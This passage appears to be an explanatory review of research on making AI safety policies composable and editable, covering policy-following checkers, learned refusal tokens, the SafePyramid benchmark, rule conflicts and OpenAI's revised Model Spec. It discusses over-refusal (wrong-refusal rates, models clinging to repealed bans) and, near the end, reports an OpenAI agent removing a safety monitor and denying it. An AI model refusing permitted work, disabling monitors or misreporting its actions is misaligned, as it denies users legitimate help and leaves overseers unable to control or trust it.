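OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025, also takes a written policy as input, but it reasons about the case before giving a verdict. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) lists two versions, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, whose weights anyone can download. *CourtGuard* (2026) includes a sample of the kind of policy the smaller version can take. Under "specialized advice", the policy prohibits medical advice without a disclaimer but allows general educational information.

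The smaller version beat the original Llama model on CoSApien but did worse on DynaBench. It also did worse on OR-Bench, which tests whether a system rejects harmless requests that look harmful. Its F1 score there was 0.469, compared with 0.630 for the Llama model and 0.831 for CSRM. OR-Bench contains only prompts, so Jiang and colleagues turned each one into an artificial answer by putting "Sure." in front of it. The low score may partly reflect this format, and it doesn't show how the larger version would perform.

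### One set of learned tokens for each rule

A chatbot might need to refuse questions about alcohol from children but answer them from adults. *MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) handles this with a few learned input tokens for each rule. Each token is a list of numbers rather than a word. Training adjusts these numbers until putting the tokens in front of a question makes the model refuse if the question falls under the rule.

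*IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes the general task, in which the language model's weights stay fixed and each question comes with a set of active rules. The model must follow those rules and answer every question they don't forbid, including questions that only an inactive rule would forbid.

Peng and colleagues trained the tokens on questions that the active rules forbid, paired with a standard refusal, and on harmless questions paired with ordinary answers. For the harmless questions, they also penalised any difference between the model's predictions with and without the tokens. This trains the tokens not to change permitted answers.

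The experiments used five categories: addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex. The researchers collected 500 questions for each and checked that several mainstream models would normally answer them, so any refusal had to come from the new rule. They compared the learned tokens with written rules in the model's input, which GPT-5 had summarised. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B with five tokens per rule:

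| Active rules | Correct refusals, written | Wrong refusals, written | Correct refusals, tokens | Wrong refusals, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7% | 10.2% | 99.8% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 13.6% | 99.8% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 51.7% | 11.2% | 100% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 44.5% | 13.9% | 100% | 1.8% |

Peng and colleagues trained the tokens on combinations of every size and tested them on combinations of the same kind, so the near-perfect results don't show that tokens work in new combinations. When they instead trained each rule's tokens separately and then combined them, the model correctly refused only about half the forbidden questions with two active rules and a third with three. They suggest that one rule's tokens take effect and suppress the others, which would fit these rates.

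Adding a rule later was easier. The researchers started with two rules and trained tokens for a third without changing the existing tokens. The model refused 99.4% of forbidden questions and wrongly refused 2.1% of permitted ones. The new rule still needed examples and training, so this method reduces retraining but doesn't eliminate it. Every rule banned a topic and used the same standard refusal, which makes the rules easier to combine than rules that require different answers.

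### Learning how to combine modules

If separately trained tokens interfere with each other, training another token could let the model combine them. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) trained one token for each of 15 instructions about language, length, format or structure, such as answering in Spanish or using 10 to 50 words. They then froze these tokens and trained an "and" token to go between them.

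The researchers trained the "and" token only on pairs drawn from 11 of the instructions. It also worked on pairs that included the other four, such as answering in German, and on groups of three. The method outperformed written instructions, merged adapters and steering signals, and using the tokens together with written instructions worked better still.

A new combination therefore doesn't always need its own training. But the test covered requirements that a program can check, such as word counts, and it isn't clear that the same "and" token would work for safety rules. Unlike writing a response in Spanish and in under 50 words, following a safety rule often requires judging what the user wants.

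Liu and colleagues' *IdeaScientist* asked several AI research systems for proposals on the composable-safety task. Some suggested using a separate adapter for each rule and another network to combine them, or adding together steering signals for the different rules. Others suggested a separate reward model for each rule, whose scores would guide the answer as the language model writes it. Adding signals or scores can let one rule outweigh another, just as a large reward can outweigh a penalty.

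One proposal treats each rule more like a constraint. It would learn a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable internal states for each rule, then move the model to a nearby state on the acceptable side of every active boundary. Such a state may not exist, and a state that looks acceptable could still produce a bad answer. The paper compares these ideas but doesn't test them.

### Long policies and exceptions

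In the MOSAIC experiment, Llama-3.2-3B showed the same decline under written rules as the larger Llama-3.1-8B. Its correct refusals fell from 61.7% with one rule to 41.9% with four. Both models are far weaker than current ones, and the written rules were summaries in one wording, so these figures don't reliably indicate how often a current model would disobey. But they show that a model can follow each of several rules much less reliably when it receives them together.

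Zhang and colleagues tested stronger models as checkers on longer policies. Their SafePyramid benchmark has 1,000 conversations, each with three policies that average about 21 rules. The checker must list exactly the rules that the conversation violates. The policies come in three levels of difficulty. In the easiest, the checker can judge each rule separately. The next adds exceptions and conditions, and the hardest restates the rules using unfamiliar concepts from an invented framework.

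In one example, a basic rule requires a chatbot to say that it isn't giving legal advice when it explains how to use a named person's social-media posts. Because the user is under deadline pressure, an exception replaces this rule, and the chatbot must instead tell the user to stop collecting data until a lawyer approves. The chatbot does neither, so it breaks the exception rather than the original rule.

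GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models tested. It found the exact set of violated rules in 54.0% of cases at the easiest level, 35.3% with exceptions and conditions, and 12.9% with the invented framework. These figures are low partly because a single mistake makes the whole list wrong. If a policy had 20 rules and errors were independent, a checker that judged each rule correctly 97% of the time would get the whole list right 54% of the time. The other two results would correspond to about 95% and 90% accuracy on each rule.

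The test also doesn't isolate the effect of having more rules, because the harder levels change the kind of rule as well. A better experiment would keep the violation the same and add more and more irrelevant rules, using current models both as checkers and as chatbots. Neither the MOSAIC nor the SafePyramid experiments do this.

Some checkers can't take a long policy. Some DynaBench policies were too long for CSRM's input, so a keyword search first picked the 20 rules that seemed most relevant to each conversation. The search usually found the right ones, but CSRM can't enforce a rule that the search leaves out.

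Engineers may be able to shorten the policy instead. In *Lattice*, Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026) had a language model revise a set of written rules by broadening, narrowing, deleting or merging them. A program kept a change only if the F1 score on labelled conversations didn't fall. The set shrank from 23 rules to 6, and its F1 score rose from 82% to 93%, mainly because the rules raised fewer false alarms. It scored 91% on new conversations. The rules also became better worded, so the improvement isn't evidence that a shorter list is better in itself.

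### Rules that go against a model's training

A model may recognise a rule but still fall back on what it learned in training. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests this by giving checkers the same image under different policies. The checkers could often detect risky content, but they didn't consistently change their verdict when the policy changed. Larger models did better but still made such mistakes. *SingGuard* (2026) addresses the problem in training by giving the same content different labels under different rules, as Jiang and colleagues did for CSRM.

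The most direct evidence about loosening a rule comes from another test of CSRM. Jiang and colleagues took answers that violated a single category, then either deleted that category from the policy or replaced its guideline with one that explicitly allowed the content.

| Policy | Share of these answers flagged |
|---|---|
| The category forbids the content | 84% |
| The category is missing | 72% |
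| The category allows the content | 14% |

Deleting the ban had little effect, but explicit permission removed most of the flags. Jiang and colleagues attribute the remaining flags to common safety norms that CSRM absorbed in training. Flags may also have remained because the other categories overlapped with the missing one. For example, an answer about fraud could still look like a violation of a general ban on unethical behaviour.

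Once the permission was written out, loosening a rule was about as reliable as tightening one. CSRM missed 16% of the answers when the policy forbade them and wrongly flagged 14% when the policy allowed them. An engineer who repeals a written rule should therefore replace it with an explicit permission and check the result, instead of just deleting the text. The old behaviour can remain after the rule is gone, as with the robot that avoided the hospital after the noise order lapsed.

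These results concern a checker, and a chatbot may be harder to make more permissive. The MOSAIC experiments only tested whether models could be made to refuse questions they would normally answer. Jiang and colleagues trained a chatbot on policies that permit some violence, but they chose Mistral-7B partly because it had little safety training. Neither study tests whether written permission can make a chatbot do something it was trained to refuse.

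### When two rules conflict

Policies can contradict themselves, especially when different people add rules over several years. Jiang and colleagues tested CSRM on policies that both banned and explicitly allowed the same content. The next table shows how often CSRM flagged answers in four of the 13 categories and overall. The overall figures weight each category by its number of answers.

| Category | Answers | Ban only | Permission only | Both |
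|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 68 | 96% | 0% | 9% |
| Violence | 166 | 95% | 1% | 32% |
| Hate speech | 29 | 79% | 10% | 59% |
| Financial crime | 35 | 94% | 3% | 83% |
| All 13 categories | 599 | 91% | 2% | 27% |

CSRM usually followed the permission over the ban, but not in every category. With both clauses, it flagged 9% of the privacy violations and 83% of the financial crimes, although it had enforced the two bans almost equally well without the permission. An engineer couldn't have predicted this difference by testing each rule separately.

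The average score also fell between the scores for the ban and the permission, so CSRM's scores apparently reflect a compromise between contradictory rules. That may be wrong for a safety rule, because a company might want the ban to override the permission, or want the checker to report the contradiction to a person. The company could state in the policy that bans override permissions, but the experiment didn't include such a clause.

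Rule conflicts in SafePyramid have a clear answer because its exceptions state which rule takes priority. GPT-5.5 still did clearly worse when the policies included such exceptions and conditions, so stating a priority doesn't guarantee that a model will apply it correctly. Neither benchmark measures what a chatbot does when its own instructions conflict.

### OpenAI's answer to incomplete rules

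Even a consistent policy will leave some cases out. The games company's policy covers severed limbs but might not cover a request for a realistic scene about picking a lock. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI revised the spec in October 2026, and the new version organises its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

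OpenAI explains the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. As models become more capable and their actions more consequential, they need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where instructions don't cover the situation. They must also remain faithful to human intent and oversight.

Explicit rules still matter under this approach. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. An updated chain of command determines which instructions apply when they conflict, but it can't by itself resolve a conflict between two clauses written by the same developer.

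The revised Spec also limits how far a model should rely on its own judgment. According to passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model shouldn't follow instructions only literally, because this fails in cases that people didn't anticipate, but it also shouldn't privately decide what someone "really" wants. For example, it can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but shouldn't treat that prediction as the user's decision. The same approach applies to instructions from developers and OpenAI.

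Mowshowitz mostly approves of the new Spec and considers it similar to the old one in practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases, where judgment has to replace a rule.

General values could also make a specific rule harder to repeal. CSRM flagged most violations even after its policy no longer mentioned them. A chatbot that relies on broader values might likewise keep applying a ban after an engineer deletes it from the instructions. That could be right if the deletion was an accident, but wrong if the company meant to allow the content.

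OpenAI's reasons for the revision are plausible, but it hasn't yet published evidence that the new approach works better. Newsroom America reports that the company is exploring new training methods to teach models the five values and will share results later. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and that a week before the revision it disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. That incident predates the new Spec, so it doesn't test the revision. A fair test would compare models trained on the old and new versions in situations that neither version mentions.
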